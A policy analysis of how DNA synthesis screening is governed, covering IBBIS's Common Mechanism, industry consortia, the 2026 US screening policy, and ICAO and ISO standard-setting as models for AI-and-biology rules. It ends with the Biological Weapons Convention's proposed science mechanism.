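IBBIS's main product is the Common Mechanism, a free program that DNA suppliers can use to screen orders. *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler, 2024) explains that the program looks for sequences of concern, finds the organisms that most closely match the order and checks whether they are regulated pathogens. The program also identifies benign genes, which matters because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless ones, and a supplier that stopped every order containing them would waste a lot of staff time. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's list of screening tools, the program flags matches of 50 base pairs or more (a base pair is one "letter" of double-stranded DNA). Someone at the company still has to decide what to do about a flagged order.

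The screening code is open-source, so suppliers pay no licence fee. They can also run it on their own computers without showing customers' designs to anyone else, which removes one commercial objection to screening.

As with the Forum's first products, independence didn't guarantee speed. NTI started the programme behind the tool in 2018 and, with the World Economic Forum, convened a technical consortium from industry, academia, government and civil society. The tool was released about six years later. NTI described it as available at the Munich launch, while Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis* dates the release to May 2024.

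Little evidence of the tool's use has been published. The Paris Peace Forum, which supported the project, lists work on DNA data storage, synthetic biology experiments and an AI protein engineering competition, and says the tool appears on major lists of software for complying with government frameworks. IBBIS's slides for a SNIA data storage conference, *Taking stock of the biosecurity landscape* (2025), name one corporate user, CATALOG, which stores data in DNA. CATALOG screens a library of short DNA components against four databases of known pathogens and toxins, then combines them without screening each combination. This is a sensible use, but the tool was meant to get DNA suppliers that hadn't screened orders to start doing so, and neither account gives the number that have.

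The project also depended heavily on one person. In November 2026 Tessa Alexanian left to run the DNA security programme at Sentinel Bio, the philanthropy that paid for the managed access framework. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), Sentinel's announcement, credits her with building the tool and driving its adoption globally. Anyone can still download the code, but someone has to maintain it.

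### Agreeing on standards and counting suppliers

People have to agree on what belongs in the database that screening software checks sequences against, and on what a supplier should ask a customer. IBBIS began consulting interested parties on this in January 2025 and launched its DNA Screening Standards Consortium that November. According to a copy of its programme page on Longterm Wiki, the consortium was still developing recommendations to strengthen existing standards, and harmonised guidance for policymakers was to come later.

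ISO 20688-2, the international standard for gene synthesis, already has a section on biosecurity, but IBBIS's slides describe that section as an overview of the expected screening with few details. IBBIS is writing supplementary guidance for suppliers, which may be the most useful thing a small body can do with a standard it doesn't control. It is also working with a research consortium on a minimum standard for checking customers, which governments could adopt.

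IBBIS presented the Global DNA Synthesis Map on 9 December 2025 at the UN in Geneva, during a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's working group. Shaw's *From DNA Synthesis to Vaccines* describes it as the first public overview of the world's DNA suppliers, their screening practices, the rules they face and the resellers of their products. The map covers more than 1,000 companies in 81 countries.

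The map is most valuable for showing how little is known about which suppliers screen their orders. Big Think reported that IBBIS had identified 69 companies that definitely screened orders and 16 that didn't, while the practices of more than 600 others were unknown. Many of the 600 may screen without publicising it. But the world's specialist body could describe the practices of only about one supplier in eight, so any claim about how much of the industry screens deserves suspicion.

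*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues that a public list of companies that screen, though meant to win them business, also shows malicious customers which ones to avoid. The strategy paper, written by Sentinel Bio staff for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, favors keeping would-be attackers unsure which companies screen. But diplomats need to know where the gaps are to fix them, and honest buyers can't reward good suppliers without knowing who they are. Publishing totals by country would help the diplomats without naming anyone, but it wouldn't help the buyers.

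### Keeper of sensitive data

In one area, IBBIS does decide what others may do. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers published the *Science* study showing that AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software. Releasing all the data would have let other scientists check and extend the work, but it might also have helped someone evade screening. The researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to release.

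Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise. A scientist who wants the data applies to IBBIS, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The material is in tiers, from low-risk summaries to the critical software, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. The material can be declassified if the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment intended to pay for this permanently.

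IBBIS's authority here comes from private agreements. The researchers had the data and chose who would keep it, and the editors of *Science* accepted the arrangement, which did not need any state's approval. Microsoft believes this is a first for a leading journal. The Forum's new working group dealt with information hazards by excluding all non-public material, but IBBIS, a private body, could hold such material when it had a clear task and funding. An endowment gives the donor less leverage than a yearly grant would, which matters when the donor is a technology company.

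The arrangement still relies on a good deal of trust. Microsoft's account doesn't name the committee's members or describe how a rejected scientist could appeal, and a non-disclosure agreement may be hard to enforce abroad. The arrangement covers the results of just one finished study. A network for sharing AI companies' threat models would be much harder to run, because the contributors compete and the material would change with every new AI model.

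### What industry bodies can do

DNA manufacturers organised themselves long before IBBIS existed. One prompt came in 2006, when someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't vetted the order properly (Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). In 2009 five leading companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and set out to write a common screening protocol. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, industry acted partly to ensure that any government requirements would be well reasoned.

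*Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025), a presentation from the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, puts the IGSC's membership at 40, from ten countries. Members meet every month to exchange news, good practice and worrying experiences. They share a database of restricted pathogens and a form for reporting suspicious orders, and their protocol is in its third version. IBBIS has also joined. Companies that earn more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can vote, while smaller companies, non-profits and academic institutions can join without a vote.

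*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* counts 36 member companies and puts their combined share of the global market at about 80%. It is unclear how this figure was estimated, or whether it refers to sales, orders or the quantity of DNA. Even if accurate, market share is the wrong measure of reach. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, so even if all 40 members sell it, they make up only about a fifth of suppliers. An ordinary customer would probably buy from a company that screens, but one who wanted to avoid screening could look among the other 160 or so.

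The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has far fewer companies to recruit. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, so it has the beginnings of a trusted network. Its public work on biology, such as the reporting tiers of March 2025, deals mainly with how companies should classify, test and describe the risks of their models.

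The IGSC asks more of its members than the Frontier Model Forum does. Its protocol covers what a supplier should do before shipping an order, whereas the Forum's tiers mostly cover disclosure. Three Forum members' reports soon fell short of those tiers. The difference may be partly because the IGSC has had 17 years to turn its guidance into routine. Both bodies' influence is also limited to their industries. The Forum doesn't control academic design tools, and the IGSC can do little about a supplier that chooses not to join.

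IBBIS can't commit companies to anything, so in that respect it is weaker than either industry group. It has an advantage with governments because it can recommend rules without having to serve the business interests of member companies.

### Can careless suppliers undercut careful ones?

*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* argues that responsible companies may struggle to compete because screening costs money and some customers would rather get their DNA quickly and without questions. There is also no agreed way to verify that a supplier screens orders, so a careless one can claim precautions it doesn't take. If this is right, a voluntary body raises its members' costs and gives an advantage to companies that don't join.

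IBBIS's side replies that a shared free tool lowers the cost of joining. Wheeler lists the cost of developing screening tools among the barriers that the Common Mechanism addresses. The reply seems correct about software, since several free tools now exist, and IFP concludes that no supplier in 2026 can credibly call sequence screening too expensive.

Checking a customer costs more than screening a sequence. Staff may have to look up the person's publications, confirm their employer and consult sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which these checks cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. The AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so a human check could cost 7% to 20% of the price of a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted check less than 2%. If those results hold in ordinary business,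 a shared tool for customer checks would help small suppliers more than another free sequence screener.

Even if screening were free, suppliers would have little reason to do it. The public gets nearly all the benefit, no one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its manufacturer without good records. Some customers will also dislike the delay. The map's results fit this pessimistic view. Some nineteen months after the tool's release, IBBIS could confirm screening at only 69 companies. IFP also reports that in several unpublished tests, screening across the industry was inadequate against a determined buyer. Its account draws on involvement in one of those tests and a review of evidence from two others, but outsiders can't examine the results.

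Slow growth in membership may also add very little safety. An IFP paper uses a model, developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, of an attacker who chooses a supplier, may be caught or deterred, and can try again after a refusal. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% hardly helped, because the attacker could still find one that didn't. Protection improved rapidly above 50% to 60%, and the paper sets a target for 2030 of 80% of companies, which is much harder to reach than 80% of the market. The result depends on the attacker being unsure who screens, and the paper was written by staff of an organisation that funds screening, but the basic logic is persuasive.

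I think the objection therefore shows that voluntary screening is not a complete solution. It is a weaker objection to IBBIS, because a free tool also makes a legal requirement easier to defend. Legislators can require small companies to screen without requiring them to buy expensive software.

### How voluntary practice becomes a requirement

Buyers can apply pressure before any law exists. Some researchers have adopted principles that commit them to buying only from companies that screen. Funders can go further by making this a condition of their grants, as the US government did in April 2024. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), scientists with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from suppliers that followed the framework.

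This had some effect abroad. IFP spoke to at least one German supplier that had adopted a screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. This is only an anecdote, and the supplier paid for its tool although free ones existed. Still, the incentive would apply to any company with similar customers. Hopkins suggests that American market-access requirements could make screening a global norm in practice, through economic incentives rather than multilateral diplomacy.

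The 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes in detail. Federally funded life scientists will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
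- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, so the government has accepted the drawback that worried IFP.

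No foundation could impose these penalties, but they apply only to people who take federal research money. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost, so careful companies will still face some unscrupulous competitors. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes American experts who raise further problems. Kevin Esvelt of MIT notes that the rule doesn't cover fragments shorter than 50 base pairs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about benchtop machines already in use, since manufacturers don't have to replace them or buy them back. A later administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

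Legislation would close some of these gaps. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar's bipartisan Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial testing. The American manufacturers whose leaders signed June's open letter would have a commercial reason to want this rule if they already pay for screening and some competitors don't.

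The UK and the European Union have moved more slowly. The UK issued voluntary guidance in 2024 and, according to IFP, has since made mandatory screening a priority. IFP cites a British estimate of £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. The EU's proposed Biotech Act is largely deregulatory, but it treats synthesis screening as a core security measure.

The voluntary bodies influenced these national documents, though it is hard to say how much. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares the UK guidance, the 2024 American framework, the ISO standard and the IGSC's protocol, and finds that they agree in five areas. For example, all support verifying every customer's identity and making further checks when an order contains a sequence of concern. This may be because governments copied industry, or because the same specialists advised both. According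 to Monrad and colleagues, Alexanian was a key adviser on several major policies while building the Common Mechanism. For a foundation without legal authority, such advice may matter as much as distributing software, but it leaves little public evidence of who influenced whom.

Success could also make IBBIS less necessary in the United States. NIST will write the screening standards there and maintain the official list of sequences of concern, work that private groups took on because governments hadn't done it. Suppliers will be able to use the Common Mechanism for federally funded customers only if it satisfies NIST's tests. However, NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford, whom 王 also quotes, doubts that the money is secure. If funding falls short, NIST may have to rely on private work, such as the 1.1 million sequences that a voluntary consortium of suppliers,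 toolmakers and scientists has already sorted by risk. In countries with no screening rules, suppliers will still have only the voluntary standards to follow.

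## How do ICAO and ISO make a standard, and how long does it take?

ICAO, the UN agency for air transport, and ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, each follow a fixed procedure to turn technical proposals into international standards. ICAO standards apply in all 193 member states except those that give notice of a different practice, while ISO standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them or a company promises to follow them.

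NTI judged ICAO's procedure too slow for AI because it takes about two years. That figure is right but covers only the time from proposal to adoption, and a rule may not apply until years later. ICAO also has a much faster procedure for urgent dangers, which is more relevant to AI than the usual one.

### From a proposal to a vote at ICAO

ICAO works under the Chicago Convention, a treaty that 52 states signed in 1944. Most of ICAO's technical rules are in annexes to the treaty, and it now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. States commit to following the standards as far as practicable, while recommended practices are only advice.

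Ideas for new ICAO rules come from several sources, including accident investigations. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff, Air Navigation Commission and Council all review a subject before it joins the work programme. A panel of specialists from governments and industry then writes a draft.

States nominate the Commission's 19 members, and the Council appoints them for their technical experience. The Commission reviews the draft and sends it to every member state and to interested international organisations, which usually have three months to comment. It then reviews the text again and makes a recommendation to the Council. The Commission is close to a full-time body. It normally meets for three nine-week sessions a year, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a page by the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA.

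All ICAO member states elect the organization's Council every three years. They fill 11 of its 36 seats with states of chief importance in air transport, 12 with states that contribute most to navigation facilities, and 13 with states chosen so that every major region is represented. Two thirds of the Council, or 24 states, must vote for a new standard. The Council then sends it to all members, and it takes effect about four months later unless a majority of them register disapproval. States should have the standard in operation by a later date, called the "applicable" date.

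A state that does not object is therefore counted as consenting. No single state can block a standard, and it would take 97 objections to stop one that the Council had adopted.

Industry has no seat on the Council, but airlines, pilots, controllers and manufacturers can put experts on the panels, comment on drafts and send papers to the assembly of all members. They have the most influence early on. InterPilot (2016), the magazine of the pilots' federation, describes the Commission's final review as a "very limited" last chance to influence a text, because major changes are difficult by then. A similar body for AI and biology could let AI companies and DNA suppliers help write rules without letting them vote on adoption.

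### Differences and audits

A state that can't or won't apply a new standard has to notify ICAO, normally within 60 days of adoption. This is known as filing a difference. ICAO can't fine the state or overrule it, but under the Convention other states can refuse to recognise its aircraft certificates and crew licences if these don't meet ICAO's minimum standards.

ICAO also audits whether its member governments can supervise their own airlines, airports and air traffic services, and it leaves the inspection of individual airlines to those governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains how the audit results put pressure on governments. ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment against ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States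 if its government fails to meet them. China and the European Union have related policies. A government that neglects ICAO's rules may lose its airlines access to some of the world's largest markets.

Poor countries sometimes fail audits because they lack trained staff, and ICAO can arrange help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and the country resolved a serious safety concern.

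ICAO depends on national regulators for most of its effect. Trager and colleagues, drawing on an interview with a senior British aviation safety official, conclude that much of the improvement in safety comes from regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together. A new body for AI could copy ICAO's council and voting rules quite quickly, but it couldn't create the national agencies needed to make them effective.

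### How long three decisions took

According to ICAO's *How long does it take for States to develop and agree on a new standard*, the process usually takes about two years, though ICAO can shorten or lengthen it.

| Decision | Proposal | Adoption | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft | 2015 | 22 February 2016, at most 14 months later | 1 April 2016, 39 days later |
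| Limits on passengers' power banks | October 2025 | 27 March 2026, under six months later | Same day |
| Aircraft tracking every 15 minutes | February 2015 | November 2015, nine months later | 8 November 2018, three years later |

The battery ban was urgent because a damaged lithium-ion cell can overheat and set off the cells around it. PHMSA, the US agency for hazardous materials transport, describes the FAA's tests of this danger in its rule *Enhanced Safety Provisions for Lithium Batteries Transported by Aircraft* (2019). In the tests, igniting the gas from fewer than seven fully charged cells raised the pressure by 1.2 pounds per square inch. A cargo compartment can withstand about 1 pound per square inch, beyond which panels may come loose and let the fire-suppressing gas escape.

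*Battery Ban Recommended* (Jackman, 2016) describes how ICAO handled a proposal to ban dense shipments of batteries. In 2015 associations of aircraft manufacturers and pilots jointly asked for a ban until safer packaging existed. ICAO's dangerous goods panel rejected a ban that October and recommended that shippers limit batteries to 30% of full charge. In late January 2016 the Air Navigation Commission overrode the panel and recommended the ban. The battery industry's association complained of "an unprecedented departure from ICAO's procedures", but the Council adopted the ban within weeks.

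The panel rejected the ban by 11 votes to 7, according to Claims Journal's *UN Panel Rejects Rechargable Battery Ban on Air Shipments Despite Fire Risk* (2015). The United States, China, Russia, Brazil and Spain supported the ban, along with the pilots and manufacturers. Ten states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, opposed it, along with the airlines' trade association. Industry representatives cast three of the 18 votes at this stage. The United States sided with China and Russia against most of its allies, which is some evidence that states can split differently on technical questions than on diplomatic ones.

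The Council could act so quickly because it didn't have to amend the treaty's annexes. The annex on dangerous goods requires states to follow a separate manual, the *Technical Instructions*, which the Council can change without waiting for states to register disapproval. As PHMSA explains, ICAO issues an addendum when there is a direct risk to life or to an aircraft. It used the same method for power banks after a fire destroyed an aircraft in January 2025. According to ICAO's *Information Related to Addendum No. 1 to the 2025-2026 Edition*, the panel met in October 2025 and the Council approved the change in March 2026, 14 months after the accident. ICAO already had the kind of faster process that NTI had hoped for.

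National law can still lag behind. The United States voted for the battery ban but didn't write it into its own regulations until March 2019, after Congress had set a deadline. The delay probably mattered less than it sounds, because PHMSA found evidence that airlines were already complying. ICAO also meant the ban to be temporary and expected a packaging standard by 2018 (ICAO, 2016), but the 2019 US rule still contained the ban.

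ICAO used the annex route for aircraft tracking. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, and in February 2015 ICAO's member states recommended that airlines track their aircraft every 15 minutes. ICAO (2015) promised to send the proposal to governments by "an expedited process", and the Council adopted it that November. Applying the rule took longer than adopting it. ICAO had planned to apply it from November 2016, but 50SkyShades' *ICAO Urges Delay in Compulsory Airliner Tracking* reports that an advisory group asked for two more years so that airlines could prepare. When the rule took effect in November 2018, most major airlines could already meet it, according to Aviation Today (2018).

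ICAO's system for locating aircraft in distress took even longer to set up. According to ICAO's *Aircraft Tracking*, the Council adopted the relevant rules in March 2016 and the shared database launched in June 2024, more than ten years after the loss of MH370. Several states have filed differences from the distress-tracking standard, and IATA's *ICAO Global Aeronautical Distress & Safety System (GADSS) and Autonomous Distress Tracking* warns that other states could restrict flights by aircraft without the equipment.

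All three decisions followed accidents or alarming test results, so they probably moved faster than most proposals. Two years is still a fair estimate for an ordinary proposal, but it is a poor guide to when conduct changes. That depends on how much new equipment people need and whether regulators treat the matter as an emergency.

For AI, it is hard to know when to use the fast route. The FAA could compare a measured pressure with the pressure a cargo compartment withstands, but evaluators of biological capability have no agreed level of tolerable risk to compare their scores with. So a council with emergency powers could meet the day after a worrying result and still disagree about whether it was an emergency.

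### How ISO makes a standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some are government agencies and others, such as Germany's DIN, are private. No treaty created ISO, and it has no power over states, but industries follow many of its more than 24,500 standards because customers or regulators expect it.

ISO's procedural rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, set out the main stages:

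1. **Proposal.** The members of a technical committee vote on whether to start a project. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and several countries must offer experts to do the work.
2. **Drafting.** A working group writes the text, and the committee comments until it reaches consensus, which for ISO means no sustained opposition on important points. It doesn't require unanimity.
3. **Enquiry.** All national members receive the draft and have 12 weeks to vote and comment.
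4. **Approval.** Members have eight weeks to vote on a final draft.
5. **Publication.**

To pass either of the last two votes, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the committee's voting members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. A committee chooses a target of 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication. Outside organisations can contribute to drafting but can't vote.

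The case closest to AIxBio is ISO 20688-2, *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 2* (2024), the standard for gene synthesis. Members voted on the final draft between 8 December 2023 and 2 February 2024, and ISO published the standard on 14 March, two months after the due date. If the committee worked to one of ISO's usual targets, the formal project began between early 2021 and mid-2022, though preparatory work may have started earlier. ISO was therefore probably no faster than ICAO usually is, even though the ISO standard does not bind governments.

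Most of the 29-page document is about product quality, such as purity and whether the sequence is correct. About one page is on biosafety and biosecurity. According to IBBIS's slides for SNIA, that section covers screening of sequences of 50 base pairs, screening of customers, laboratory security and cybersecurity. The slides also list the document among those whose adoption varies between countries.

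In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, but even the requirements apply only to suppliers that want to claim they meet the standard. Other suppliers can legally ignore it unless their government has adopted it or a customer has put it in a contract. Governments have more reason to adopt it than guidance that a foundation writes alone, because it has passed a formal international vote and World Trade Organization rules encourage them to base technical regulations on international standards.

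The standard also has gaps that matter more as the technology changes. For example, it covers only double-stranded DNA. In June 2026 ISO received a proposal for a third part, *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 3* (2026), that would fill many of these gaps. It would explain how to carry out the second part's biosecurity section and extend that section to RNA, single-stranded DNA and benchtop machines. It would also cover customers who split an order among several purchases, and screening by a sequence's likely function rather than its resemblance to a listed pathogen. Screening by function could catch some of the AI-redesigned proteins that conventional software misses.

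The proposal is at ISO's preliminary stage, so the development period has not yet begun. Even if members had approved it immediately, the three possible targets would put publication between December 2027 and June 2029. The new American screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, so suppliers with federally funded customers will need to comply with that policy before they can buy the ISO document. The project's scope also excludes legal obligations, binding lists of sequences and any particular software. These exclusions allow the committee to write something that many countries can accept, but they leave the most contentious decisions to governments.

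### Two years of AI releases

Suppose someone had proposed international guidance on biological evaluations of AI in December 2024, and a body had adopted it after the usual two years, in December 2026. These are some of the main models that developers announced in between:

| Months after the proposal | Models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 |
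| 6–11 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 12–17 | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 |
| 18–23 | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 |

The change in the models' risks over this period is a bigger problem than the number of models. In May 2025, five months in, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The firmer warnings about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came in April 2026, sixteen months in. By then, on ICAO's usual schedule, governments would probably have commented on the draft or been about to, and major changes would have been getting difficult. The body would have risked adopting guidance based on an earlier, weaker form of the danger.

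Rules on how to report a test would have stayed useful longer than rules that named a particular test or a safe score, which could have become obsolete before adoption. An international body could follow ICAO's division between annexes and manuals. States could adopt a short, stable duty to test models for dangerous biological capabilities and report the results in a comparable form. A technical panel could keep the names of the tests and the details of the safeguards in a manual, and revise it every few months. Adopting the duty would still take years, but the body wouldn't have to repeat the process for every generation of models. States would also have to trust the panel with more discretion than they usually give experts, particularly if its changes could delay a company's product.

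### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, who came from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, propose a more ambitious body than a standard-setter. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, in the way ICAO audits governments. The proposal covers civilian AI in general, but the report cites designs for biological agents as one of the dangers that call for action.

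The organisation would first agree minimum standards with national regulators, then examine whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. As sketched, the scheme would require countries to license the development and release of models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Countries without the staff to do this could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

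Certified countries would enforce the scheme by refusing imports of products that contained AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to it. Governments often hesitate to punish one another for breaking an agreement, because the one that acts bears the cost while the others share the benefit. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that let uncertified products in would lose its own certificate, so countries would enforce the restrictions by default. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

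Certifying countries also makes secrets less likely to leak. National officials would inspect the companies, so the international staff would see much less of how the models worked. A Chinese company wouldn't have to open its records to an inspector who might pass them to Washington, or the other way round. The people writing the standards would still need to know a good deal about the technology. The report accepts that information could leak this way, but argues that many useful standards require no trade secrets.

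Trager and colleagues acknowledge that rivalry between the most powerful states weakens their proposal. These states broadly agreed about aviation and about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but they compete in AI and might use the organisation to learn about each other's companies. Trager and colleagues therefore leave open whether the body should belong to the UN, and in one version they make it an independent non-profit. They also warn that if one large market left, others might follow. They wanted states to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, and suggested that a smaller group could start alone. Britain held such a summit in November 2023, but three years later states had not created the organisation.

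Their reply to the problem of rivalry is more convincing for biology than for AI as a whole. Even rival great powers share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and stopping small groups from acquiring the means to threaten them. The joint statement by NTI and China's arms control association fits this view, but it came from unofficial talks, so it isn't evidence that either government would accept certification.

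### What would replace landing rights?

Aviation has two features that make ICAO's system work. An airliner has to land somewhere, so a foreign government can refuse to let it in. And a few manufacturers build nearly all large airliners, so regulators who influence those companies influence nearly the whole fleet. Whether AI and biology have anything similar depends on where one tries to intervene.

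The most advanced language models come closest to having few manufacturers. About ten developers matter, and they depend on advanced chips that only a few companies can make. A developer that wanted customers in Europe or the United States would have a strong reason to operate from a certified country. Keeping out models from uncertified countries is harder. A government can stop a company from selling access to a model, but once the developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them across a border. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and say export controls will have to evolve. They also suggest marking the origin of digital files, which might help honest companies show that a product was compliant but wouldn't constrain someone planning an attack, who doesn't need certification. Controlling chips limits training more than use, because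 running a model takes far less computing power than creating it.

Biological design tools fit the analogy badly because so many developers make them. Universities usually give the tools away, so the threat of losing a market means little to them. Most of the tools would probably also fall below the proposal's computing-power threshold, which was chosen with general-purpose models in mind. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also require a great many laboratories doing harmless work to get licences.

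Synthetic DNA is the best match because it is a physical product that is often sold across borders. A group of states could admit DNA only from countries whose regulators made every supplier screen its orders, and admit benchtop machines only if they had built-in screening. Suppliers elsewhere would then have the same reason as foreign airlines to want their governments to meet the required standard. The German supplier began screening because its customers wanted American grants, which suggests that this kind of pressure can work across borders.

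Certifying countries would have one advantage over the American policy of certifying suppliers, because a national regulator would have to oversee all of a country's suppliers, including those that never sell abroad. But the scheme would depend heavily on regulators that mostly don't exist yet, and a country could hold a certificate while one of its suppliers ignored the rules. The United States reduces the equivalent risk in aviation by making its own assessments in addition to ICAO's. Importing states would probably need to make their own checks too, by placing suspicious orders to see which suppliers filled them.

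Border checks would be weaker for DNA than for aircraft, because a tube of DNA fits in an envelope and looks like any other clear liquid or dry powder. Customs officers would rely mostly on paperwork, so the rule would influence established companies more than smugglers. The rule also couldn't stop someone from buying DNA from a careless supplier in their own country if that country had chosen to go without a certificate.

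## Could the Biological Weapons Convention or the World Health Organization take on the work?

Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would need a new international organisation, and states haven't been eager to create one. Two existing arrangements deal with biological danger. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, bans biological weapons. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, advises governments on laboratory safety and on research that others could misuse. Neither was designed for AI, but using one of them could avoid years of argument about a new body's membership and purpose.

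### What the Convention bans

States that join the Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological and toxin weapons. The text doesn't mention use, which the 1925 Geneva Protocol had already prohibited, but members have agreed that the ban covers it. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), 189 states have joined and four more have signed.

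The Biological Weapons Convention bans any biological agent or toxin unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty uses it instead of a list of forbidden pathogens, so the ban extends to pathogens and toxins that nobody has discovered yet, as the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains. A weapon based on an AI-designed virus would therefore be illegal under the existing treaty.

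The Biological Weapons Convention binds states, but most of the people who could reduce biological risk work for companies and universities. Each member must stop anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons, but it can choose how. The treaty doesn't require governments to make DNA suppliers screen their orders or AI developers test their models, and nobody is responsible for checking what governments have done. UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in December 2026 that the Convention has no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance. Its only staff are a support unit of about four people.

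States tried to deal with verification first, setting up a group in 1994 that spent several years drafting a legally binding protocol. It would have required governments to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch determined cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. The talks stopped and have never resumed.

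The same objections would apply to AI. Equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons, so an inspector may find nothing that proves intent, and an AI company has at least as many secrets to protect as a drug company.

### The proposed science body

In December 2022 the Convention's review conference, which normally meets every five years, decided to develop two mechanisms. One would assess scientific developments and advise members, and the other would support cooperation and assistance, which matters most to poorer states. The conference gave a working group 15 days of meetings a year, from 2023 to 2026, to recommend how to set them up. The group's mandate also covers verification, national laws, transparency and the Convention's finances. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block its report.

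The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes the proposed science mechanism in detail. The chair issued this version in October 2025, and delegates have since revised parts of the text.

| Part | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each member state that nominates one | Meets for four days a year and reviews assigned topics broadly |
| Reporting Committee | 25 experts, appointed by the review conference from states' nominees | Meets for six days a year and writes findings and recommendations |
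| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 experts, some from outside the mechanism | Study one technical question for a limited time |

All the experts would serve as individuals and could only advise. Committee members could come from biology companies as well as universities, research institutes and military organisations, and the chair of a temporary group could invite other specialists from industry. Someone from an AI developer or DNA supplier could therefore take part only if a government nominated them or a chair invited them, and the company would have no say over the agenda.

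The mechanism might take only about a year to go from question to report, less time than the AIxBio Global Forum took to complete its first products. Under the October 2025 draft, the Review Group would normally meet within 90 days of the member states' annual December meeting, and the experts would report to the next annual meeting.

Assigning the experts a new problem would be harder. The review conference would choose the broad themes by consensus, and the annual meetings could assign topics only within them. If one conference chose themes that excluded AI, the experts might have to wait five years for the next. Temporary groups are meant to add flexibility, but each would need funding and approval through a "silence procedure", in which a proposal goes ahead unless a member state objects, so a single government could block a group whose work it didn't want.

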